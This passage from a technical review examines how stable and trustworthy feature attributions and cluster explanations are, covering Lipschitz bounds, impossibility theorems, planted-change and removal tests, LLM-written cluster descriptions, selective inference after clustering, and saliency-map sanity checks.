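With a linear mapping, noise that leaves the group means unchanged also leaves TGT's loss unchanged, but with a curved mapping the loss can change. Suppose the representation is r(x) = x², the initial group has a mean of 1, and every point in the target group is at 3. The target group's mean representation is 9, so without the penalty the shift is 2, because (1 + 2)² = 9. If noise moves half of the target points to 2 and the other half to 4, their mean is still 3, but their mean representation becomes (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The shift then has to be √10 − 1 ≈ 2.16, even though the difference between the group means is still 2.

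Curvature also affects feature attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, propose a measure of how much an attribution changes between neighbouring inputs. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the local Lipschitz estimate is:

L(x) = the maximum of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x

For example, if moving the input by 0.1 changes the attributions from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the change in attributions has a length of 0.57 and the ratio is 5.7. The measure uses only neighbouring inputs because very different inputs need not have the same explanation. For data that can't be changed slightly, such as categories, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over other points in the dataset. Their formula has "argmax", evidently by mistake, since that would return an input rather than a ratio.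 *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the same measure with an ordinary maximum.

No value of L is right for every purpose, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L only to compare methods. They describe L as a ratio without units, but doubling a model's output doubles its gradients and therefore doubles L for a method that uses them, so even these comparisons need care.

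The gradient is the simplest attribution for which we can bound L. It consists of the slope of the output g with respect to each feature. In one dimension, the slope changes between two points by the integral of the second derivative, so

|g′(x′) − g′(x)| ≤ (largest |g″| between x and x′) × |x′ − x|

When the attribution is the derivative g′(x), moving the input changes it by at most the distance moved times the largest value of |g″| between the two points. If g(x) = x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the attribution by 0.2. With several features, the same bound holds if |g″| is replaced by the largest factor by which the matrix of second derivatives stretches any vector.

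Many neural networks have no such bound because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the border to the next. Suppose the output is the larger of two features, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. At (1.001, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (1, 1.001) it is (0, 1). The output is 1.001 at both points, which are only 0.0014 apart, but the change in gradient divided by the distance between the points is 1,000. We can make this ratio as large as we like by choosing points closer to the border.

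The k-means example has the same structure. The evidence for a cluster is the smallest of several linear functions, so its gradient jumps at the border where the nearest rival cluster changes. The faulty records moved this border across x. Noise in x could also change the gradient by moving x across the border.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) studies changes to an input that leave the output unchanged. The inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient through a large angle. For example, if the output is x₁² + x₂², the surface is a circle. A step of 0.1 along the circle turns the gradient by about half a degree if the radius is 10, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

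"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, between two inputs on a surface where the network's output is constant, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance along the surface. This distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look alike can have very different explanations. The proof replaces ReLU with a smooth version, softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which gets closer to ReLU as β increases. The largest curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, as long as the gradient isn't close to zero nearby.

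Because the bound grows with β, Dombrowski and colleagues recommend computing the explanation using softplus with a small β, often about 1, while leaving the network unchanged. Between z = −0.05 and z = 0.05, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.488 to 0.512. Using softplus makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the model, since a unit that is off at z = −0.05 gets almost half of the full slope.

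Averaging over noise has a similar effect. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input, and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, fits a linear model to the outputs at such copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that both methods have a Lipschitz constant equal to the largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This constant does not depend on the number of features. If the largest gradient is 1 and σ is 0.5, moving the input by 0.1 can change the explanation by at most 0.1. More noise lowers this limit, but it also makes the explanation depend more on the model's behaviour further from the input.

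An explanation's purpose determines whether it should be more stable than the model it explains. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer looking for faults may want to see every feature that affects the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone studying the process behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently. Smoothing could hide the fault the developer is looking for.

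Worst-case limits also don't show how often a typical input is affected. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the model has one kink, a step of 0.1 crosses it only about 1% of the time, even though L is unbounded near the kink. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore use the probability that a function is smooth between nearby inputs. They show that models that are smooth in this sense tend to have stable explanations. A large network has many kinks, so this probability has to be measured on the network itself.

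### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Even a stable attribution may reveal little about how the model responds when a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline set of reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

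The theorems also assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is normally the case. They also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond in opposite directions when that feature changes slightly. Let each model have one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = 2 − x, which falls everywhere. The other falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, then rises with a slope of 1. Both have f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 1, so both attributions are −1. Raising the feature slightly above 1 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's.

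Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the set has both. Therefore, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case over the possible models, its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms. The result covers questions such as whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a loan, and whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore.

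The same construction shows how a change in the data can mislead an analyst. Suppose retraining changes the second model only at low values of x, so that f(0) becomes 0. The attribution for the input at 1 then goes from −1 to +1, although the model is unchanged near that input. Retraining could also reverse the slope near the input while the attribution stays the same.

Some methods and models escape these theorems. Standard attribution methods describe linear models correctly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, since a slope describes exactly that. A user can also try different values of the feature and see what happens to the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials this takes for a model whose output changes by at most L times the change in its input. With n random trials, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ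 is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect of a single feature with 92% probability. For ten features changing together, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features.

TGT also avoids this problem, because it outputs a shift rather than scores that add up to a difference in output. Correctness and coverage also test the model directly, by applying the shift and checking where the points land.

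Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the worst-case theorem applies beyond contrived models. First, for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from that of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and found that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. All the methods were close to guessing on images, although treating single pixels as features made this a particularly hard test.

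Stability can conflict with usefulness. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a result by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven showing that attribution methods whose scores change continuously with the input can fail where the right advice reverses. For example, if the output is x² and a user wants to increase it, the user should raise x at 0.01 and lower it at −0.01. A method that gives nearly the same advice at both points is wrong at one of them.

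### How often these cases occur

These derivations do not show how common the problems are in real data, and estimating that would require a survey of many datasets. An analyst can check some of the conditions in a particular dataset, for example by comparing the evidence over the two nearest rivals, looking for strongly correlated features or measuring the spread of each group.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 40 of the 43 others, partly because one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count and datasets with more features have more pairs.

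Most of the datasets came from a collection chosen for testing machine learning methods, so Caraker and colleagues caution that the rate may be lower in practice. Correlation alone was not enough to make two features switch order. In loan data from Lending Club, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important to the models. The survey covers only rankings of features in tree models, so it gives no rate for changes of the nearest cluster, unequal spreads or curvature.

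## Tests that plant a known change in the data

Analysts rarely know the right explanation of a real dataset, so they often judge an explanation by whether it fits background knowledge. An explanation can pass this check even when the data are mislabeled, as probably happened with the Heart Disease results in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*. TGT gave sex as the difference between a moderate-risk group and a high-risk group, with the women in the high-risk group. Plumb and colleagues found this consistent with heart disease being the leading cause of death in women. They also accepted an explanation in which the low-risk patients were the ones with exercise-induced angina, because angina accounted for these patients' symptoms. But the disease labels were probably reversed, so the "high-risk" patients were probably the healthy ones. Their table counts 164 patients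 with heart disease and 138 without, while the dataset's public documentation counts 139 with and 164 without.

A tester can avoid such judgements by putting a known difference into the data and checking whether the explanation names it.

### Synthetic data with a correlated copy

Plumb and colleagues generated 400 points with four features. The features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus random noise, and their combinations form four groups. Feature x₃ is pure noise, and x₄ is the near-copy of x₁ described earlier. They used an autoencoder to reduce each point to two numbers, then explained the differences between group 0 and the other groups using TGT and, separately, the difference between group means.

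| Feature | 0 to 1, TGT | 0 to 1, means | 0 to 2, TGT | 0 to 2, means | 0 to 3, TGT | 0 to 3, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.09 | −1.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −1.02 |
| x₂ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| x₃ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| x₄ | 0.00 | −1.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −1.03 |

TGT and the baseline both find x₁ and x₂ and give almost no weight to the noise feature. The baseline also changes x₄, the copy of x₁, whenever it changes x₁, while TGT never uses x₄. Averaged Integrated Gradients also picked out the copy. TGT is less accurate about the size of the changes, shifting x₂ by 0.88 and 0.71 where the groups differ by about 1. TGT and the baseline did equally well on correctness and coverage, so you could not tell from those scores alone that the baseline used the copy.

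Plumb and colleagues count x₄ as a wrong answer because x₁ causes it. That judgment is debatable, because the groups do differ by about 1 in x₄, and lowering x₁ in the process that generated the data would also lower x₄. TGT's explanation lowers x₁ but leaves x₄ unchanged, which gives points that this process almost never produces. TGT is better for finding the fewest features that separate the groups, but the baseline describes more accurately how their members differ.

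If the trained network's representation had been linear and had weighted x₁ and x₄ equally, moving a group by changing x₁ alone would have taken a shift of about 2. The shift in the table is 1.09, so this network probably relied mostly on x₁, which would make TGT's explanation correct.

### The modified-data test

To test on real data, Plumb and colleagues copied one group of points, shifted one or two of the copy's features, and added the copy to the dataset. The correct explanation of the difference between the group and its copy is then the shift.

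| Dataset | Shifted feature | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | Sepal width | −0.4 |
| Boston Housing | Share of land zoned for large residential lots | +0.9 |
| Boston Housing | Property-tax rate | −0.5 |
| Heart Disease | Resting electrocardiogram result | −0.9 |
| Heart Disease | Exercise-induced angina | +0.6 |

They also added random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each shifted value, so the increase in the zoning feature varied between 0.8 and 1.0 across districts. The features must have been on a common scale, since the raw tax rates in Boston Housing are in the hundreds.

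Plumb and colleagues chose the shifts so that the copy would stay roughly within the range of the original data and form its own, approximately distinct group in the representation. If the copy had landed on top of another group, TGT would have had no difference between the two to explain.

They then compared three sets of explanations:

- Original: the original representation, applied to the original data
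- Modified: the original representation, applied to the data with the added copy
- Retrained: a new representation, trained on the data with the added copy

TGT identified the shifted features and approximately recovered the sizes of the shifts in both the modified and the retrained sets. Reijnaers and colleagues later reran the test.

Plumb and colleagues attribute the errors in the sizes to the L1 penalty. For a single feature, the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the representation moves by a for each unit of the feature, and the planted shift is s, a positive number. The loss for an estimated shift δ is a²(δ − s)² + λ|δ|, which is lowest at

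δ = s − λ/(2a²)

or at zero if this value is negative. With s = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 if a = 1, but only 0.5 if a = 0.5. A planted shift of 0.4 would disappear entirely in the second case. The penalty can therefore hide a real change in a feature to which the representation is not very sensitive.

Plumb and colleagues also checked whether the new group altered the explanations of the old ones. They found no significant differences with the original representation, where a new group can affect these explanations mainly through the vectors that TGT shares between pairs. After retraining, the explanations were generally similar but noisier. They set no threshold for a significant difference. They also didn't compare the retrained set with retraining on the original data alone, so it is unclear how much of the added noise came from the new group and how much from training again.

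### How demanding the test was

TGT could easily have named the right feature by luck on Iris, where only one of four features had changed. A lucky guess was much less likely on Boston Housing and Heart Disease, where two features had changed, because 13 features form 78 possible pairs and 14 form 91. Other pairs can also produce the same movement, so TGT is not guaranteed to select the pair that the tester changed. Its success on these two datasets is good evidence that it can recover a planted shift through a learned representation.

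But the test favoured TGT, because the planted change was a translation of a whole group, which is exactly the form of a TGT explanation. Real groups often differ in other ways that the test did not include, such as a doubling of every value or a wider spread.

Using only shifts that formed their own groups also excluded some of the cases most likely to mislead an analyst. If a disease changes a gene that the representation ignores, for example, sick and healthy cells will overlap on the plot, and TGT will report no difference between them. The test can't measure how often this happens, although its choice of shifts is reasonable for checking whether TGT describes the representation accurately.

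A more serious problem is that the simple baseline, subtracting the means, would have done better than TGT. The copy is identical to its source in every feature the tester left alone, so the difference between their means is exactly zero there. In the shifted features, the only error is the average of the added noise. For the 108 patients in the copied Heart Disease group, this error would typically be about 0.006, and the L1 penalty would not shrink the estimate. Plumb and colleagues report only TGT's results on the modified data, which show that TGT can find a planted shift but give no reason to prefer it to the baseline.

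The Heart Disease copy is also unrealistic, since exercise-induced angina is recorded as yes or no and can't rise by 0.6.

### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Testing a feature attribution also requires checking that the model uses the planted feature, because an attribution should score the features that the model uses. If a tester adds a watermark to every photo of one bird species, a classifier might still tell the species apart by their plumage and ignore the watermark. A low score for the watermark would then be correct.

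Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by randomly relabelling photos of two similar species and altering only the photos whose new label is positive. Only the alteration then predicts a photo's label, so a classifier that ignores it will be right about half the time. With 200 test photos, such a classifier has less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95% accuracy, so any classifier that does reach it must be using the alteration.

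An earlier test without this safeguard placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label, on the assumption that an accurate classifier must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. The test was therefore wrong to treat the background as the correct explanation.

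They trained 100 classifiers, each on a random pair of species and one of five alterations: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy percent of the classifiers passed 95% accuracy. For these, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region:

share inside the region = sum of |scores| inside the region / sum of |scores| over the whole image

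SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was the best of the five attribution methods tested. On average, it placed 69% of the attribution inside a region that covered 40% of the image. Spreading the attribution evenly over the image would have placed 40% there, so SHAP did better than chance but still assigned almost a third of the attribution to parts of the photo that could not predict the label.

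The methods were worse at explaining negative predictions, because a classifier can recognise an unmarked photo by its lack of a watermark, which is hard to highlight. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share inside the region also did not rise consistently as the classifier became more accurate during training. SHAP did better when the watermark was easier to see, but people need attributions most for artefacts they can't easily see.

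Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, changed every article to "the" in positive reviews, and changed every article to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but its attention weights, which determine how much each word's internal representation counts towards the prediction, barely favoured the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes these weights, so it may have attended to an article's information at another word's position. Either way, a person reading the weights would not have found the words that determined the prediction.

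A planted test also needs a known answer that measures the same quantity as the method's output. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) trained models on data from a simulated steel furnace, for which they could calculate how sensitive the steel's carbon content was to each input. Averaged gradients came close to the true sensitivities when the model was accurate, while SHAP and LIME did badly. But SHAP estimates a feature's contribution to the output, not the output's sensitivity to it. The scoring also multiplied every method's result by the feature's value. If the output is 2x and x averages zero, then at x = 3 this multiplication turns the gradient of 2 into the correct contribution of 6, but turns a correct SHAP value of 6 into 18. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours methods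 that estimate sensitivity.

### Cluster descriptions written by language models

Some newer systems explain clusters in sentences. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its assistant Claude. Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups the summaries with k-means, and has a model write a title and description for each group. It then sorts the groups into broader categories.

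Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the Clio system on conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio formed and described its own small clusters, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

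Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, in 18 categories. Some of these categories overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Tamkin and colleagues also think Claude's reluctance to discuss harmful topics made both the test conversations and the summaries worse.

The 94% figure was easier to reach because Clio received the list of correct categories. Even a vague or partly wrong description can still lead to the right choice between financial planning and theology. Claude also wrote the conversations, and probably expressed each topic more clearly than real users would. When Clio had to invent the broad categories itself, Tamkin and colleagues judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

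Reviewers also checked descriptions of real conversations by hand. They judged 99% of the titles accurate for 100 clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% for 83 clusters of conversations that safety tools had flagged. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly didn't belong there. This check uses more realistic data, but it relies on the reviewers' judgement instead of a known answer.

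In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) directly compare planted and real groups. Their system uses a language model to describe what went wrong in each of another model's failed answers. It then sorts the descriptions into types of error and names each type. For the planted version, they chose the error types themselves and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rephrase each one many times. For the real version, they sorted 297 failures from 12 datasets by hand.

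| Measure, with GPT-4o doing the sorting | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true or human grouping (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Match between the descriptions of error types | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The drop has several causes. Rephrasings of one sentence are much easier to group than separate descriptions of real failures. GPT-4o also explained only about two thirds of the individual failures correctly, and these mistakes carried over into the grouping. People could also reasonably group the same failures in different ways, such as by cause or by symptom. Newer models would probably score higher on both versions, but the gap shows how much a planted test can overstate performance on real data.

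A test can also check the descriptions without any true labels. In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) describe such a test for Google's system for finding topics in conversations. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads the descriptions of all the clusters and a few conversations from one cluster, then tries to pick the cluster they came from. If the judge often fails, the descriptions are too vague or wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that known labels can mislead when they don't match the analyst's purpose. For example, the labels in a set of film reviews may record whether each review is positive, while the analyst wants to group the films by genre. A good description of the genres would then get a low score.

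### Removing the features that an explanation names

A tester can also remove a difference instead of planting one. If an explanation names the features that hold a cluster together, deleting those features should break up the cluster. This test works on data with no planted change because the tester doesn't need to know the right explanation in advance.

In *FADEx*, Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026) use such a test on their own attribution method. FADEx explains why a point lies where it does on a plot made with UMAP or t-SNE, two common methods that place similar points close together. It fits a linear model to the positions of the point's neighbours, then scores each feature by multiplying the feature's value by the position's sensitivity to that feature.

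They took a sample of about 560 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels, and removed the 15 highest-ranked pixels from the images of zeros. They measured the effect with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means that the point lies between two clusters.

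Removing the pixels that FADEx ranked highest broke up the cluster of zeros under UMAP and mixed it with the eights under t-SNE. The silhouette score fell substantially in both cases. Removing the top pixels from ClusterShapley, an older method that needs to know the clusters in advance, had a similar effect, while removing those from two other methods left the cluster largely intact. Meneses and colleagues then removed between 1 and 15 features from two clusters of digits and two clusters of patients with skin diseases. Removing the features FADEx ranked highest disrupted all four clusters more than removing randomly chosen ones.

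Random removal is a fairly weak comparison for images of digits, because many of the 64 pixels are blank and deleting a blank pixel changes nothing. FADEx multiplies by the pixel's value, so it never ranks a blank pixel highly. Removing the 15 brightest pixels would be a better comparison, because it would show whether the sensitivity part of the score adds anything.

The same multiplication affects a test by Meneses and colleagues. They generated three clusters in 12 features and shifted a different set of four features by 2 in each cluster. The four shifted features had the highest average FADEx scores every time. But their absolute values were around 2, while the others averaged 0.5, so they would have scored about four times as high even if the plot had been equally sensitive to all 12 features.

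Removal tests can also give the wrong answer when features overlap. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one leaves the output unchanged, so the test wrongly counts that input as useless. Retraining the model after each removal doesn't solve this. If the original model depends on x₁ but a model retrained without it does equally well using x₂, the test will wrongly count x₁ as unimportant.

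The most common objection to removing features is that it creates unnatural inputs. A zero with 15 pixels missing is unlike any digit in the data, so its new position may reflect the damage rather than the importance of those pixels. Removal can also make a cluster more compact, because its members all lose the same features. This may be why the silhouette score of one skin-disease cluster began to rise again when Meneses and colleagues removed many features. They think the score rose because the whole layout reorganised, and they consider small and moderate removals more informative.

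Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that unnatural inputs can badly distort the insertion score. This score is the classifier's average confidence as an image's pixels are restored to a blank image in order of their attributed importance. They built attribution maps by optimising the score directly. On one network these maps scored 0.73, while the best standard method scored 0.49. But the same optimisation also worked on completely black images. Across six networks, it made the classifier output the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the classes tested.

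Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the classifier's prediction on the original photo. The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score on one network and 82% on another, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods. The classifier was recognising the partly blank images mostly through channels that had not supported its original prediction.

This is a strong objection to using insertion scores alone, especially for methods that optimise them, but a weaker objection to removal tests in general. The standard attribution methods didn't show the same fault. For the same network, the optimised maps also did worse than every standard method on the deletion score, which is measured by removing the most important pixels first. FADEx was not optimised for removal, so its results are less open to this criticism.

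Filling the gaps with realistic values may reduce the problem. In a table of patients, for example, a tester could replace a removed blood pressure reading with a similar patient's reading instead of zero. Each value would then be plausible, but the combination might still not occur in any patient.

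## Tests on data or models with nothing to explain

A planted change tests whether a method can find a difference that exists. For the opposite test, a negative control, the tester runs the method on data without groups or on a model that has learned nothing. If the differences it finds there look as convincing as its usual results, the usual results are weak evidence that any difference is real.

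The synthetic dataset of Plumb and colleagues included a pure-noise feature, which served as a small negative control because no correct explanation could include it. But the four groups in the dataset were real, so this control could not test explanations of groups created by the clustering algorithm itself.

### Clusters in a single population

Suppose 100 cells are all of the same type, and the activity of one gene follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with k = 2 splits the cells near the mean, with about 50 on each side. The upper half of the distribution averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 and the lower half averages about −0.8, so the cluster means differ by about 1.6 standard deviations.

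A t-test divides this difference by its standard error. The standard deviation within each half is √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.6, so

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

For groups chosen without looking at the gene, a value this large would have a probability below 10⁻²⁰. But splitting a single population at its mean usually gives a t between 11 and 16, so the false-positive rate is practically 100%. More data makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 cells t rises to about 132 even though the means still differ by 1.6.

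The t-test fails because it compares groups that were defined using the same measurements. K-means put the high values in one cluster and the low values in the other, which guaranteed a difference. Biologists often test genes this way after clustering cells. Chen and Witten (2022) point out in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* that Seurat, a leading software package for single-cell data, runs such tests with a note that users should interpret the p-values cautiously.

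The problem doesn't show up in correctness and coverage either. Suppose the representation is the gene's activity itself, the explanation is "raise the gene by 1.6", and two cells count as near if they are at most 0.2 apart. Correctness and coverage are then both about 0.92, within the range that Reijnaers and colleagues measured on real datasets.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. An analyst could find the cut at 0 using 50 cells and then use it to assign 50 new cells to the two groups. The cut would still separate high values from low ones, so the means would still differ by 1.6 and t would be about 9. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same failure in simulations where they assigned each held-out point to a cluster using its three nearest neighbours in the clustered half.

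### Correcting the test for the clustering

Gao and colleagues correct the test by taking into account how the data led to the choice of groups, an approach called selective inference. They assume that each data point i has an unknown true mean μᵢ and that its measurements vary around this mean with normally distributed noise. For two clusters C₁ and C₂, the null hypothesis is that the true means have the same average in both:

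(1/|C₁|) × the sum of μᵢ over C₁ = (1/|C₂|) × the sum of μᵢ over C₂

In the example with one population, every μᵢ is 0, so the null hypothesis is true wherever k-means makes the cut.

An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The corrected p-value is the same probability among only those datasets in which the algorithm would return the same clusters. To calculate it, Gao and colleagues hold everything fixed except the distance between the two cluster means, then work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means were 4 apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more.

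For example, take two clusters of ten points each, with two features and a noise standard deviation of 1. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the means are at least φ apart is exp(−φ²/0.4). If the observed distance is 1.5 and the algorithm finds these clusters only at distances above 1.4, then:

ordinary p = exp(−1.5²/0.4) ≈ 0.0036

corrected p = exp(−1.5²/0.4) / exp(−1.4²/0.4) ≈ 0.0036/0.0074 ≈ 0.48

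A distance of 1.5 would be rare for groups chosen in advance, but about half of the datasets that produce these clusters have a distance at least that large. If the observed distance were 2.2, the corrected p-value would be 0.0007.

Gao and colleagues prove that a corrected test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% when its assumptions hold. They also tried it on two datasets of blood cells whose types were already known. One contained 600 memory T cells, so it had no known groups, and the other contained 200 cells of each of three types. They divided each dataset into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters.

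| Data | Clusters compared | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell type | 1 and 2 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20 |
| One cell type | 1 and 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.27 |
| One cell type | 2 and 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.70 |
| Three cell types | 1 and 2 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Three cell types | 1 and 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸² |
| Three cell types | 2 and 3 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷³ |

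The ordinary test gave the same answer whether or not there were groups to find, while the corrected test distinguished the two cases.

Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. Many different sequences of steps can lead k-means to the same final clusters, and checking them all would take too long. They therefore compute the p-value using only datasets in which k-means gives every point the same assignment at every step as in the original data. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends their test to several pairs of clusters at once.

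These tests compare whole clusters, but cluster explanations are about individual features. Chen and Gao therefore developed a corrected test for one feature at a time in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023). They divided 833 T cells of one type into four clusters and tested 500 genes, using a threshold meant to limit false discoveries to 20% of the genes identified as different. They identified more than 60% of the genes as different with the ordinary test and almost none with the corrected test.

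The ordinary test can also give false positives for some features when the clusters are real. Chen and Gao simulated two groups that differed in only two of ten correlated features, and the ordinary test gave p-values that were far too small for the other features. This is probably because noise determines which cluster k-means assigns borderline points to, and correlated features share some of that noise.

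### Assumptions and loss of power

The corrected tests assume normally distributed noise with known variance, but gene activity data are counts whose variance depends on their mean. Analysts also have to estimate the variance, and real differences between groups can inflate the estimate. The tests then miss more real differences but don't produce more false positives.

Even with a good estimate of the variance, the corrected test can miss differences that are easy to see. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For three pairs of clusters containing different species, the corrected p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the clusters looked separate on a plot. The observed distances were close to the smallest at which the algorithm would still find the same clusters, as in the example with 1.5 and 1.4. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel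 and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar corrected test missed some real differences between penguin species, and attributes this to low power. Chen and Gao found that power also falls as features become more correlated, especially with k-means. A large corrected p-value is therefore not evidence that two clusters are the same.

Real data may also contain groups that the tester doesn't know about. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six clusters, and a few pairs of clusters had small corrected p-values. The clusters in those pairs mostly looked quite different from each other, so the test may have found real styles of handwriting. Simulated data avoid this uncertainty but are less realistic.

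The corrected tests are hard to apply to the explanations of Plumb and colleagues, who chose their groups by hand on a learned representation. The calculation requires knowing which groups would result from slightly different data, and a person can't regroup the data thousands of times. If an algorithm chose the groups instead, Gao and colleagues' approximation by random sampling might work, but the analyst would probably have to retrain the autoencoder for every sample.

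A small corrected p-value is also evidence only about the data. The test could correctly detect a difference in a gene that the representation ignores, like gene C in the earlier example.

### Random weights and random labels

For feature attributions, the usual negative control removes what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for saliency maps, attributions that score each pixel of an image. If a map stays the same after the model loses everything it learned, the map can't be explaining what the model learned.

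The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until the whole network was random. The label test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images because its training labels were unrelated to the pictures. The test then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

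| Method | How it scores pixels | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by the output's sensitivity to it | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | Sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's value or its change from a baseline | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
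| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change | Map changes but still highlights most of the object |

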